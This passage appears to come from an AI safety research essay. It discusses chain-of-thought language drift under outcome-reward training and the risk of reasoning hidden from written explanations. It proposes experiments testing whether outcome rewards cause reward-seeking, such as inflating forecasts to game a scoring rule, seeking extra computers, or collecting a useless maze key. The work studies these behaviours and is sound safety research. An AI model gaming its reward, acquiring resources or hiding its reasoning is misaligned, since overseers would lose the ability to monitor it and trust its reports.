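Written reasoning can also become unreadable. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that reinforcement learning on checkable answers allows the language in a chain of thought to drift without limit, while training a model to reproduce example texts does not. An outcome reward gives two chains of thought the same score if they lead to the same answer, however strangely one is worded, whereas a prediction loss on example texts penalises each departure from normal wording. In Koller's experiments, drift appeared when models had to learn reasoning that researchers could not draw out of the original model. Koller also proves that developers can't limit the drift without limiting the expected reward.

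Turtel and colleagues' forecaster fits this result. Its thoughts became harder to read even though its reward came from a proper scoring rule. So scoring only predictions doesn't keep thoughts readable if training reinforces each thought according to how well the resulting prediction scores.

LawZero's design should resist drift better, because the Explainer's statements use the same language as the data and the Predictor has to score them as claims. But the Predictor is a neural network that can do part of the reasoning internally while it computes a probability. If that hidden part grows as prediction improves, the written explanations will show less of what produced an answer. The safety case would then depend more on the claim that dangerous networks are rare, and nobody has been able to measure how rare they are.

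### The missing comparison

To choose between Bengio's explanation and the rival one, researchers need models that reason equally well but differ in whether training ever rewarded them for outcomes. They could teach three copies of one base model to reason in different ways. The table gives the results each explanation predicts.

| How the copy learns to reason | If outcome rewards cause reward-seeking | If capable reasoning causes it |
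|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on tasks and checkable answers | Strong | Strong |
| Reinforcement of thoughts that help to predict fixed text, as in RLP | Weak or absent | Strong |
| Prediction of worked solutions written by people | Weak or absent | Strong |

The copy in the last row needs solutions written by people because solutions from an existing reasoning model could pass on that model's habits. The base model's training text should also contain as little as possible about graders and AI systems that cheat, because all three copies might imitate it.

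Researchers would stop training each copy when it reached an agreed score on reasoning tests that none of the copies had trained on. This looks possible at a small scale. In the RLP study, Qwen3-1.7B scored only a few points higher after ordinary training in reasoning than after RLP, so stopping the ordinary training early would give two models with similar scores. But small models may not show reward-seeking at all. If the copy trained on outcomes doesn't show it, researchers would learn nothing about the cause by finding that the other two don't either, so they would have to choose a model large enough for reward-seeking to appear.

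Højmark and colleagues' method suits this experiment because it implants beliefs by training a model to predict documents, so researchers can use it on a predictor without adding any outcome reward. The documents could be about scoring rules. In one set, forecasters would be judged by a rule that favours exaggeration, while their readers would want calibrated probabilities. In the other, the rule would favour calibration, while the readers would want bold forecasts. If the evidence supports a 70% chance of rain, a predictor that reports its estimate will announce 70% after training on either set. One that seeks a good score will announce 70% when it believes the rule favours calibration, and close to 100% when it believes the rule favours exaggeration.

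Researchers could give the same copies the rainfall test, in which a high forecast brings the predictor more computers, and Arghal and colleagues' mazes with the useless key. The mazes would show whether outcome rewards make a model more likely to collect things that usually help, even when they don't help with the current task. Arghal's team studied only one model, so their results can't show where its tendency to go for the key came from.

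With about 300 trials per condition, as in the promise test, a difference of less than eight percentage points could easily be chance. That many trials would be enough to detect a gap as large as the early o3 checkpoint's 16 points. Showing that a predictor has almost no such tendency would take about 20,000 trials per condition, which would bring the margin of error down to one point.

Leading AI companies are best placed to run the comparison at the scale where o3 showed the effect, because they have the computing power and the intermediate checkpoints. But they have little commercial reason to train the two copies that get no outcome rewards, since those copies would probably be less useful as products.
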